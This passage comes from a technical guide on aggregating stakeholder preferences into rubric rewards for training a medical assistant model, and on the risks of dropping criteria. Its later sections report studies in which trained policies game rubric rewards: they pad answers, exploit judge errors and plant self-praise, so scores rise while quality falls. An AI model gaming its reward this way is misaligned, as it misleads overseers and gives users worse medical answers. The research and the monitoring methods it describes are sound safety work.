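Stakeholders may also disagree about what a term means, as with the two senses of "fair". One group may take "respect for the person's choices" to mean not arguing with someone who declines treatment, while the other takes it to mean describing every option, including those doctors advise against. The developer can write two criteria, or choose one meaning and record the choice.

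If the groups agree on the facts and the wording but still differ on how much clarity to give up for a complete list of criteria, they disagree about weights. The developer needs a rule for combining their preferences only in this case. Before using one, the developer should divide the list differently and question the groups again to check that the difference remains, since it may come from biases in how people state weights.

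To find out which kind of disagreement it is, the developer can have both groups score the same responses on one criterion at a time. If the scores differ, the groups probably disagree about the facts or about what the criterion means, and their reasons will show which. If the scores match but the groups still prefer different responses, they probably weight the criteria differently. *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria* (Baucells and Sarin, 2002) describes a committee in which independent experts supply the scores and the members judge only how much each criterion matters. For the health assistant, pharmacists could score the doses without getting extra say over how much warmth matters.

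A vote can help with factual questions, because a varied group is less likely to overlook something. But votes on related questions can contradict each other. Suppose one reviewer finds a response both accurate and clear, a second finds it only accurate, and a third finds it only clear. A majority then finds it accurate and a majority finds it clear, but only one reviewer finds it both. If a response must be both to pass, the developer has to decide in advance whether to count votes on each criterion separately or on whether the response meets both.

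Agreement can also hide a factual dispute. A hospital might want more people to come in for check-ups while an insurer wants fewer. Both might ask for long explanations of symptoms, the hospital because it expects them to prompt visits and the insurer because it expects them to replace visits. They can't both be right. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue that society need not endorse a unanimous choice that rests on contradictory beliefs, so the developer should ask stakeholders for their reasons even when they all agree.

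### Two groups and three responses

Take two groups of users who agree on the facts and on what the criteria mean. New patients give harm avoidance a weight of 0.8 and non-refusal 0.2. Long-term patients, who know their medicines well, use the opposite weights. For the earlier question about a safe amount of painkiller, the policy produces three responses (with invented scores):

| Response | Harm avoidance | Non-refusal | New patients' score | Long-term patients' score | Score with averaged weights |
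|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: refuses to discuss doses | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Y: gives the dose without a warning | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Z: gives a rough dose and a vague warning | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Both groups rank Z second, and it is the only response that neither group scores at 0.20. But Z comes last when the developer averages the groups' weights, and no other shared weights would rank it first. If harm avoidance has weight w, X scores w and Y scores 1 − w, so at least one of them always scores 0.50 or more, while Z always scores 0.45.

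That isn't necessarily a mistake. A policy that gives X half the time and Y half the time earns both groups an average of 0.50, which is better than always giving Z. People who care only about the average should prefer the mixture, while people who object that every answer in the mixture fails somebody badly should prefer Z.

### What social choice theory adds

*Social choice theory* studies rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use this theory to decide whom to ask for feedback, what form it should take, and how to combine it. They expect the result to be fairer, better informed and more widely accepted. Their strongest argument is that a reward model trained on many people's comparisons already combines their preferences,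 in a way its developers may never have examined.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) identify *Borda count* as the rule by which standard reward learning ranks responses, given unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each response any score. In an election, Borda count gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival.

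Under this rule, adding a near-copy of an answer can change the winner. If 60 new patients prefer X to Y and 40 long-term patients prefer Y to X, X wins by 60 points to 40. If we then add Y′, a slightly worse wording of Y that everyone ranks just below it, X gets 2 × 60 = 120 points, Y gets 60 + 2 × 40 = 140, and Y′ gets 40. Y now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this problem is more likely here than in an election.

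A rule without this weakness may have others. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least two people and three options, no rule based on rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete and consistent group ranking.
- If everybody prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two.
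- No one person's preferences always decide the outcome.

Most practical voting rules give up the fourth condition. Under Borda count, for example, Y′ can affect whether X or Y ranks higher. Rules that give up this condition can still give very different results. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues with 23 voters and three options, three well-known voting methods each produce a different winner.

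Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings, which don't show how much each option is worth to people. X is worth 0.80 to new patients and Z is worth 0.45, but their ranking would be the same if Z were worth 0.21 or 0.79. Keeney (1975), in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, replaced the rankings with numerical utilities and kept five similar conditions. Many rules meet these conditions, which roughly require that the group's score never fall when one person's utility rises and that it depend on at least two people's utilities.

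If outcomes are uncertain, the choice narrows to a weighted sum:

u_group = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + k_n u_n

where no k is negative and at least two are positive. Keeney's proof relies on the economist John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955. It assumes that each person and the group all judge uncertain options by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent whenever every member is. It also needs everybody to assign the same probabilities, another reason to settle facts first. A policy gives its responses with certain probabilities, so the theorem applies to training if stakeholders accept these assumptions.

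Keeney himself shows why stakeholders might not accept what the theorem requires. Suppose one option uses a coin toss to choose which of two people to satisfy, and another uses a coin toss to choose whether to satisfy both or neither. Each person has a 50% chance either way, so the theorem requires the group to be indifferent, but many would find the second option fairer. The same objection applies to mixing X and Y.

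The theorem doesn't determine how large each k should be. Using equal values assumes that going from the worst response to the best matters equally to both groups, though equal values look neutral in the example because each group's scores run from 0 to 1. If the difference matters twice as much to long-term patients, because they ask about doses every week, then k is 1/3 for new patients and 2/3 for long-term patients. X then scores 0.40 and Y scores 0.60, so they no longer tie. Neither theorem provides this comparison between people, so somebody has to make it.

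### Averaging the weights

Averaging is the easiest option to explain, and Harsanyi's theorem supports it. If everyone uses the same scores on each criterion, averaging also respects unanimity, meaning that if every group's weighted score is higher for one response than for another, the average is higher for that response.

Fitting weights to everyone's pooled comparisons can produce a reward that ranks two responses in the opposite order to the one every annotator prefers. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this for rewards built as a weighted sum of fixed features. The fitting method has to use one set of weights for all comparisons, and it may reduce its total error more by fitting the others well than by getting the unanimous one right. The proof doesn't show that such cases are common, but it is a reason to ask groups for their weights directly.

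Stakeholders can also negotiate an average of their weights. Baucells and Sarin show that, under their assumptions, two people who agree on the scores need to compromise on only one weight. Suppose one person's weights for three criteria are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the other's are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If they settle on 0.22 for the first criterion, they have moved 60% of the way from the first person's weight to the second's. The other two weights must also move 60% of the way, to 0.36 and 0.42. They can't favour one person on the first criterion and the other on the second, because the pair might then reject an option that both of them prefer.

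The main drawback is that training can give a small majority near-total control. If 55% of the panel are new patients, the average weight on harm avoidance is 0.53, and X beats Y by 0.53 to 0.47. With a drift penalty of γ = 0.02, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of X against Y by exp(0.06/0.02), or about 20.

Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the new patients claim weights of 1 and 0, the average for two equal groups becomes 0.6 and 0.4, and X wins. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a median is less vulnerable to this. When three people rate a response 3, 6 and 6, the first person can lower the average from 5 to 4 by claiming 0, but the median stays at 6. If the median is used for weights, however, a group with 51% of the members gets exactly the weights it wants. With three or more criteria, the separate medians may not add up to 1, and rescaling them can give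 people a reason to exaggerate again.

### Reporting results for each group

The developer can also report each group's score separately. Reporting 0.80 for new patients and 0.20 for long-term patients is more informative than reporting a single score of 0.50, and it shows who loses from a change in the policy. It also requires no comparison between people. But training still needs a reward, so the developer must still choose a rule for combining the scores, though separate reports can inform that choice. The reports also depend on how the developer defines the groups, since a single report on "patients" would hide the conflict in the example.

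### Protecting the worst-off group

Another rule gives each response the score from the group that likes it least. X and Y then get 0.20 and Z gets 0.45, so Z wins. This differs from taking the minimum across criteria because, within each group, a high score on one criterion can still offset a low score on another. The rule protects small groups because their size doesn't affect the result.

The rule selects Z if the developer applies it to each response, but it selects the equal mixture of X and Y if the developer applies it to the policy's averages. That mixture gives both groups an average of 0.50. The developer should ask stakeholders whether they want protection in each response or on average.

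Ranking responses by their minimum score across groups can be very wasteful. It ranks a response that scores 0.46 for both groups above one that scores 0.45 for the first group and 0.95 for the second. Multiplying the groups' scores is less extreme. Z still wins, with a product of 0.20 against 0.16 for X and Y, but the response scoring 0.45 and 0.95 now beats the one scoring 0.46 for both groups, by 0.43 to 0.21. Both rules give a group a reason to exaggerate how badly a response serves it. The minimum rule also needs scores that are comparable between groups.

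Ordinary preference data often can't support rules that protect minorities. If each person compares X and Y once and half choose X, everybody may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer X and the other half Y. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, while two can be enough to identify the different types of people under certain conditions. Developers who want to protect minorities should therefore ask each person several questions and record which answers came from the same person.

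### Letting the weights vary

A single policy can't give each group its favourite response without information about which group it is serving. Gans (2026) proves in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that training on one weighting can reduce performance under another. If the best response under the training weights isn't the best under the users' actual weights, a policy that is trained strongly enough scores below a system that learns the users' weights before choosing a response.

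The cost is easy to calculate for the example. Start with a model that gives X, Y and Z equally often, and train it on the new patients' weights:

| Training | Average for new patients | Average for long-term patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Weak (γ = 1) | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Strong (γ = 0.1) | 0.79 | 0.21 |

Choosing Y for the long-term patients would have given them 0.80. Before training, the policy produced Y in one response out of three. After strong training, it produces Y only about once in 420 responses, so generating a few responses and picking the best one for the user would rarely help.

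Gans's result is a theorem, not a measurement of the loss in real language models. The loss disappears if the same response is best under both weightings. The alternative in the theorem is also idealised, since it can always find the best response. Gans acknowledges that training on one weighting may be better when generating and comparing several responses takes too long.

Giving the policy the desired trade-off as an input could avoid both the loss and the extra responses. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach, conditional multi-reward training, on image generators. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of images and pushes the model towards the overall winner, even on dimensions where that image was worse. Jang and colleagues also give the model each pair's result (win,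 loss or tie) on five dimensions, including beauty and fit to the text prompt. Users can then ask for a win on all dimensions or only some when they generate an image.

They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each method on the same amount of data. The table shows how often automated scorers preferred the results to those of the original model:

| Training | Average over six scorers | Fit to the prompt (CLIP score) |
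|---|---|---|
| DPO | 66.7% | 60.4% |
| DPO, only pairs without conflicts | 78.7% | 62.8% |
| Conditional training | 81.1% | 57.6% |
| DPO, only pairs with conflicts | 59.0% | 56.4% |
| Conditional training, only pairs with conflicts | 77.0% | 56.0% |

The conditional method learned much more from conflicting pairs, but it beat DPO trained on conflict-free pairs by only 2.4 points. Four of the six scorers had also supplied training labels. The method also led on the other two, by 82.9% to 79.2% and 76.7% to 76.6%.

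Steering worked better for some dimensions than for others. Asking for beauty alone raised the beauty win rate from 91.8% to 95.8%. Asking for fit to the prompt alone raised the prompt-fit win rate from 57.6% to 59.0%, still below that of ordinary DPO. The experiment used images, and the inputs in training were wins, losses and ties, not weights such as 0.8 and 0.2. The results make the approach worth trying for text, but they don't show that a language model would follow a group's weights accurately.

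Even with a perfectly steerable policy, someone has to decide who sets the weights in a conversation. Letting users choose works best when the answer affects only them. A new patient could choose the long-term patients' setting without being able to handle a dose given without a warning, and that patient's children may suffer the consequences. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems can divide people unnecessarily, and that a government may need a single system for everyone. Whoever sets the weights, the health assistant's gates should stay the same for all users.

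### Letting an accountable body decide

Some disagreements will remain, and a named body can settle them, such as a hospital's ethics board or a panel of citizens. Keeney describes how one person or a group could set the k's. They would answer questions that resemble those in swing weighting, but compare groups instead of criteria. If the body decides that moving new patients halfway from their worst response to their best is worth as much as moving long-term patients all the way, then 0.5 × k₁ = k₂, which gives k₁ = 2/3 and k₂ = 1/3.

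This makes the comparison between people explicit, so others can challenge it. The body can also consider laws and effects on people outside the panel. But its members have to imagine what each outcome means to other people, and Keeney does not claim this is easy. If the members can't agree, the method produces no weights. The groups that lose may also reject the result, especially if they had no part in choosing the body.

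An accountable body is useful even if it only chooses between averaging, protecting the worst-off group and letting users set the weights, because somebody has to answer for that choice.

### Finding where the weights decide the winner

Before anyone argues about a rule, the developer should check how often the groups' weights lead to different responses:

1. Take a varied sample of prompts and generate several responses to each.
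2. Score every response once on each criterion.
3. Rank the responses under each group's weights.
4. Mark the prompts where the groups have different winners, and calculate how much each group would lose if it got the other's favourite.

In the example, each group would lose 0.60 with the other's favourite and 0.35 with Z. On another prompt, the groups might have different winners but lose only 0.02. Suppose the groups agree on the winner for 150 of 200 sampled prompts and would lose very little on another 30. The choice of rule then matters for the remaining 20, few enough for people to read. Real disagreements may be similarly concentrated, as they were in OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec.

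For these 20, the developer should first look for better responses. An answer that gives the exact dose with a proper warning could score close to 1 on both criteria. Any response that scores above 0.80 on both is better for each group than its current favourite, so the groups can accept it without settling their disagreement.

If no such response turns up, the developer can show both groups the responses and the ranking each rule produces. Baucells and Sarin recommend displaying the ranking after a compromise and reopening the agreement if people are unhappy with the result, because they may not realise how much they gave up until they see it.

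## Checking the shortened list under training

Removing six objectives from the Swiss wastewater plan did little harm partly because its 13 options stayed the same, whereas a model's responses change during training. A developer might drop clarity because clear responses also tend to be accurate, but the evidence for that pattern comes from the old policy's responses. Training on the remaining criteria produces different responses, and none of those criteria preserves the pattern.

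### How optimisation breaks a correlation

Suppose three criteria must share a limited resource, such as the amount of text a patient will read. The resource totals 1, and the true value of a response is the sum of the square roots of the amounts used for each criterion. The old policy uses 0.3 for each criterion and leaves 0.1 unused. The developer drops the third criterion and trains on the other two.

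| Amounts | Measured value (first two) | True value (all three) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 1.18 | 1.73 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 1.34 | 1.66 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The measured value rises throughout. The true value also rises while the policy uses up the spare resource, then falls as the policy takes from the third criterion's share. Most of the decline comes late, because the square root is steepest near zero.

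The deletion could easily have passed a correlation test before training. Suppose the old policy's responses differed only in overall effort, with some scoring (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and others (0.3, 0.3, 0.3). The third criterion then has a correlation of 1 with the sum of the other two, and dropping it changes no ranking. Once every response uses the whole resource, the third criterion gets only what the other two leave, and the correlation becomes −1.

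### The theorem on incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this problem in general. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that covers only J of them, where J is less than L. They make four main assumptions:

- The person's utility and the robot's objective are continuous, and each rises whenever an attribute it covers rises.
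- A resource limit restricts which states are possible, and more of any attribute uses up more of the resource.
- The robot keeps improving its objective until it approaches the highest possible value, or without end if there is no highest value.
- For every utility level u, the possible states with a utility of at least u form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for the person.

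If an attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough, the robot eventually brings the person's utility down to any given level u or below, however low u is and whichever J attributes the objective covers. A simpler theorem in the same paper shows that if the robot settles on a final state, every missing attribute ends at its minimum. In the example, the third criterion does fall to its minimum, but that minimum is 0, so the true value stops falling at 1.41.

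One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to make the robot hold the missing attributes constant, so that any gain in its objective is a real gain. In the example, the policy would stop at (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), where the true value of 1.73 is almost the maximum. They acknowledge that this is hard when there are many missing attributes and some are unknown.

The other remedy is to change the objective at regular intervals. Each time, the person chooses the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the utility gained per additional unit of resource. At (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), the sensitivity is 0.75 for each of the first two criteria and 1.58 for the third, so the third should go back into the objective. This guarantees improvement only near the current state, and only if the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the person can react. Combining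 the two remedies gives a stronger guarantee. If each round's objective covers the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds the others constant, the process converges on the best possible state, provided that utility is concave and the resource constraint is convex.

### Where language models don't fit

Some of the theorem's assumptions are too pessimistic for language models. A model can become more accurate and clearer at the same time, especially early in training, so the criteria don't always compete for a fixed resource. Scores between 0 and 1 can't fall without limit, and developers stop training long before the reward reaches its maximum. The theorem also assumes that the objective measures its own attributes correctly, which is too optimistic because a judge makes mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit.

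The usual training objective also includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show how such a penalty can help. They start from the correlation r between the measured and true reward on the starting policy's responses, and prove that

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [measured gain / σ_measured − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The σ's are standard deviations under the starting policy, and χ² measures drift. It equals the average ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, taken over the new policy's responses, minus 1.

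Earlier, keeping 12 of 18 criteria gave a correlation with the full score of 0.82 if the criteria were unrelated and 0.99 if every pair correlated at 0.5. If training raises the short list's average score by one standard deviation, the formula guarantees a gain on the full list only if χ² is below 3.1 in the first case and 50 in the second. At those limits, the new policy's responses are on average about 4 times as likely as before in the first case and about 51 times in the second. Both limits are easy to exceed with text. If each word of a 100-word response becomes 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 130 times as likely. Beyond the limit, the full score may still rise, but the original correlation no longer guarantees it.

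In an experiment with language models, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one for training. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. The best-tuned standard penalty, based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, raised it to 16.81, and a penalty based on χ² did slightly better, at 16.94.

Other results for the KL penalty are less encouraging:

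- Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough. Some policies then earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured didn't appear to have such errors, and a rubric score capped at 1 can't grow without limit.
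- *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 with a judge that doesn't reason before scoring. According to a stronger judge, all the policies gamed the reward about as much as one trained without the penalty.
- In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), removing the penalty improved results after a certain amount of training. With the penalty, performance on some guidelines, such as giving a detailed and specific solution, got worse as training went on.

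The penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether towards clearer writing or away from it, so a developer can't rely on it to protect a dropped criterion. Some rubric training doesn't use the penalty. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on a weighted sum with the penalty switched off roughly halved the score on physicians' consensus criteria.

### Rising rubric scores and falling quality

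*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides the closest evidence on missing criteria. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, using a judge that agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92% of criteria. After training, the panel preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it did not.

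The judges also rated five qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

In a sample of the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, and 8.6% was on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. The policy could therefore score higher by adding material, and longer responses also contained more false claims. We would expect this if the reward lacked criteria for conciseness and relevance, but the researchers did not add those criteria and train again, so the cause isn't certain. Models also supplied all the ratings, and they may rate short answers differently from how patients would.

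A criterion's score can fall during training even if the criterion stays on the list. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the criteria for general chat into five groups and tracked each group's score through training. The total score kept rising while the score for communication style stagnated. When they removed the part of each group's score that the other groups could explain, the remaining style score fell. Criteria about conciseness made up about a third of the style group's weight, and their scores fell steadily even though they were still in the reward.

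Their remedy is to standardise the score for each group and then weight all the groups equally. On Arena-Hard, a test of general chat, this raised the average late in training from 67.4 to 72.5, and the responses were shorter. Equal weighting without standardisation lowered the average to 64.8. Neither version suits a stakeholder rubric, because both replace the stakeholders' weights with equal ones. Still, the finding means that a developer using such a rubric should also watch the kept criteria with low weights.

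Judge errors can make the rubric score rise too. To measure this, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* takes the criteria that the policy has just learned to satisfy and calculates the share that the whole panel rejects. With a weak judge, the share grew from 39% to 65% on medical prompts, while with the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error, making up 32.9% of more than 53,000, was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the response met only one part. Merging criteria creates more of these two-part items, so a developer who merges should also check the parts separately.

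### Leaving criteria out at random

*Rubric Dropout* tracked the quality of models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters as they trained on medical and science rubrics averaging about 30 criteria. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger one scored responses to separate test prompts, using criteria that weren't in the training rubrics.

With the 8-billion-parameter model and medical rubrics, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. A constant bias in either judge couldn't make one score fall while the other rose, but a bias that changed with the policy's style could.

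Their remedy is to leave out random criteria at each step. They leave out the same ones for all responses to a prompt, so comparisons within the group stay fair. Before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, this multiplies every response's average advantage by the same factor, so the stakeholders' relative weights stay the same on average. The advantage becomes noisier for a response that relies on one heavily weighted criterion than for one that is a little better on many.

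These are the stronger judge's average scores over steps 400 to 600:

| Model and subject | All criteria | About 30% left out | About 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |

The best score during training hardly changed, so the main benefit was a slower decline afterwards. In the 8B medical runs, leaving out about 60% of the criteria did worse than leaving out none, probably because too few remained to cover what makes an answer good.

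The block version, which leaves out similarly worded criteria together, scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size. But almost every figure comes from a single training run. The 4B model on medical prompts, the only combination with repeated runs, shows how much scores can vary by chance. Independent dropout scored 26.2 in the earlier run and 23.1 in the later one, while the block version scored 25.1 and 25.9. The 2.8-point advantage comes from the later runs. In the earlier runs, independent dropout scored 1.1 points higher. The later independent run also did no better than using all the criteria.

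Experiments by Xia and colleagues independently support the basic method. With a 4B model, leaving out 30% or 50% of the criteria raised scores late in training by 1.3 to 4.2 points on four benchmarks.

Random dropout doesn't make it safe to delete a criterion permanently. The policy can't ignore a randomly dropped criterion for long because it returns at another step, whereas a deleted criterion never does. Random dropout may also work less well on a short list. Halving the health assistant's six scored criteria would leave three, and some steps would then reward neither accuracy nor harm avoidance. The researchers mention the option of never dropping certain criteria but did not test it.

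### Criteria that separate good from excellent

Some criteria look unnecessary because the current policy's responses are too weak for them to matter. If most responses get the diagnosis wrong, a criterion about ordering the right scan will rarely decide which response is better, but it may decide many comparisons once the policy usually gets the diagnosis right.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why errors in ranking the best responses do the most harm. A response's probability grows exponentially with its reward, so high-scoring responses soon dominate. For example, if the starting policy's rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the drift penalty γ is 0.1, the top tenth of its responses make up about 63% of the trained policy's output.

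In one of their tests, ordinary rubrics picked the better of two weaker responses 66.2% of the time, but the better of two stronger ones only 40.3% of the time. The second figure is below half because they counted ties as errors, and a rubric that can't separate two good responses often gives a tie.

To improve the rubrics, Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare two strong responses and turn the differences into new or revised criteria. For each prompt, they could repeat this with the two responses that scored highest under the latest version of the rubric. The table shows results after training on health prompts, with the win rate measured against a stronger version of the same model.

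| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Revised with one pair of good responses | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Revised with one pair of excellent responses | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Revised with four pairs of excellent responses | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Revised with four pairs from a more varied set | 34.4% | 0.351 |

In longer training, performance under the first three kinds of rubric peaked early and fell quickly, while the last kind delayed the decline. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winning responses, so part of the improvement in win rate may reflect its biases. HealthBench is a better check because physicians wrote its criteria.

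A developer can use the same comparison to test a proposed deletion. Before dropping a criterion, they should check whether it distinguishes between excellent responses written by stronger models, as well as between the current policy's responses. If it distinguishes between the excellent ones, it will probably matter later in training. Stakeholders should review any new criteria a model suggests, since they may not care about every difference it finds.

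### Monitoring the dropped criteria

The developer can keep watching dropped criteria without putting them back in the reward:

1. Before training, save the wording of every dropped criterion and each part of every merged one. Score the old policy on them, using a fixed set of prompts that training won't use.
2. Every 20 steps or so, have a stronger judge score new responses to those prompts on both the kept and the dropped criteria. Never use these scores as a reward.
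3. Repeat the redundancy tests on the new responses.
4. If a dropped criterion separates from the kept ones and gets worse, return to an earlier version of the policy, restore the criterion and continue training.
5. Have stakeholders read samples and look for faults that no criterion describes.

For the health assistant, the saved list would include cited sources and stated doubts, with separate scores for dangerous doses and missed emergencies. The comparison between user groups should follow the same schedule.

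Checks need to be frequent because a policy can change quickly once it finds a shortcut. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for a known irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The policy began to exploit the feature in six of eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. In five of those six, use of the shortcut grew by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The policy exploited a feature sooner if that feature had tended to appear in successful responses early in training. Stand-ins for quality, such as citations, often appear in such responses, so they need watching closely from the start.

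The number of prompts also limits what the check can detect. With 500 responses, the margin of error for a criterion that half of them meet is about 4 percentage points either way. A sample that size is enough to notice a large decline in clarity, but not to find rare faults reliably. If 1 response in 1,000 recommends a dangerous dose, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. To find such faults, the developer needs prompts written to provoke them.

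A better test than repeating the correlations is to fit a formula that predicts the dropped criterion from the kept ones on the old responses, then compare its predictions with the actual scores on new responses. When the kept scores bunch near the top, their correlation with any other criterion tends to fall, even if nothing has gone wrong. If every new response fails the dropped criterion, there is no correlation to calculate. In the square-root example, the old responses had equal amounts of all three criteria, so at (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) the formula would predict 0.45 for the third criterion, which is 0.35 above the actual amount. The true value is still slightly higher there than at the start, so the warning comes before training has done net harm.

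Stakeholders should decide whether a shortfall matters, and the swing weights give a first estimate of its importance. If the dropped criterion had a weight of 0.1, a shortfall of 0.35 lowers the overall score by 0.035 on the original scale. The developer can compare this loss with the gain on the remaining criteria.

The criterion needs to be restored before the policy stops meeting it altogether, because a criterion that every response in a group fails has no effect on training. Sometimes the problem is a criterion still in the reward. For example, restoring the clarity criterion won't help much if the policy is getting credit for accuracy by listing irrelevant facts. *CARE* distinguishes between a criterion with a loophole, which needs rewriting, and a behaviour that no criterion covers, which needs a new one.

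A signal that takes fewer resources to compute can help decide when to stop training, though it can't replace these checks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* takes responses the policy wrote with the rubric in view and measures how much less likely the policy would have been to write them without it. This gap narrows as the policy absorbs the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. With the weak judges, the training score kept rising and didn't show when to stop. But the gap depends on the rubric, so it can't reveal damage to something the rubric leaves out.

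People therefore have to read the responses. The developer can show stakeholders an old and a new response to the same prompt, in random order and without the rubric, and ask which they prefer and why. The sample should include some random prompts and some where the new response scores very high on the rubric, since a policy that has found a shortcut will get high scores by using it.

A general preference model can help find further cases. Xia and colleagues took such a model's scores, removed the part that the rubric could explain, and added the remainder to the reward. The average Arena-Hard score late in training was 79.6, compared with 77.1 for the preference model alone and 67.4 for the rubric alone. The remainder therefore contains information that the rubric lacks, but it reflects the tastes of whoever supplied the preference data. A developer working for particular stakeholders can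 use it to choose which responses those stakeholders read, without adding it to the reward.

The readers should include the people whose concerns the developer dropped or merged, because they are the most likely to notice if the problems they raised get worse. If several readers describe the same new fault, the developer can write a criterion for it and check whether it overlaps with the rest of the list.
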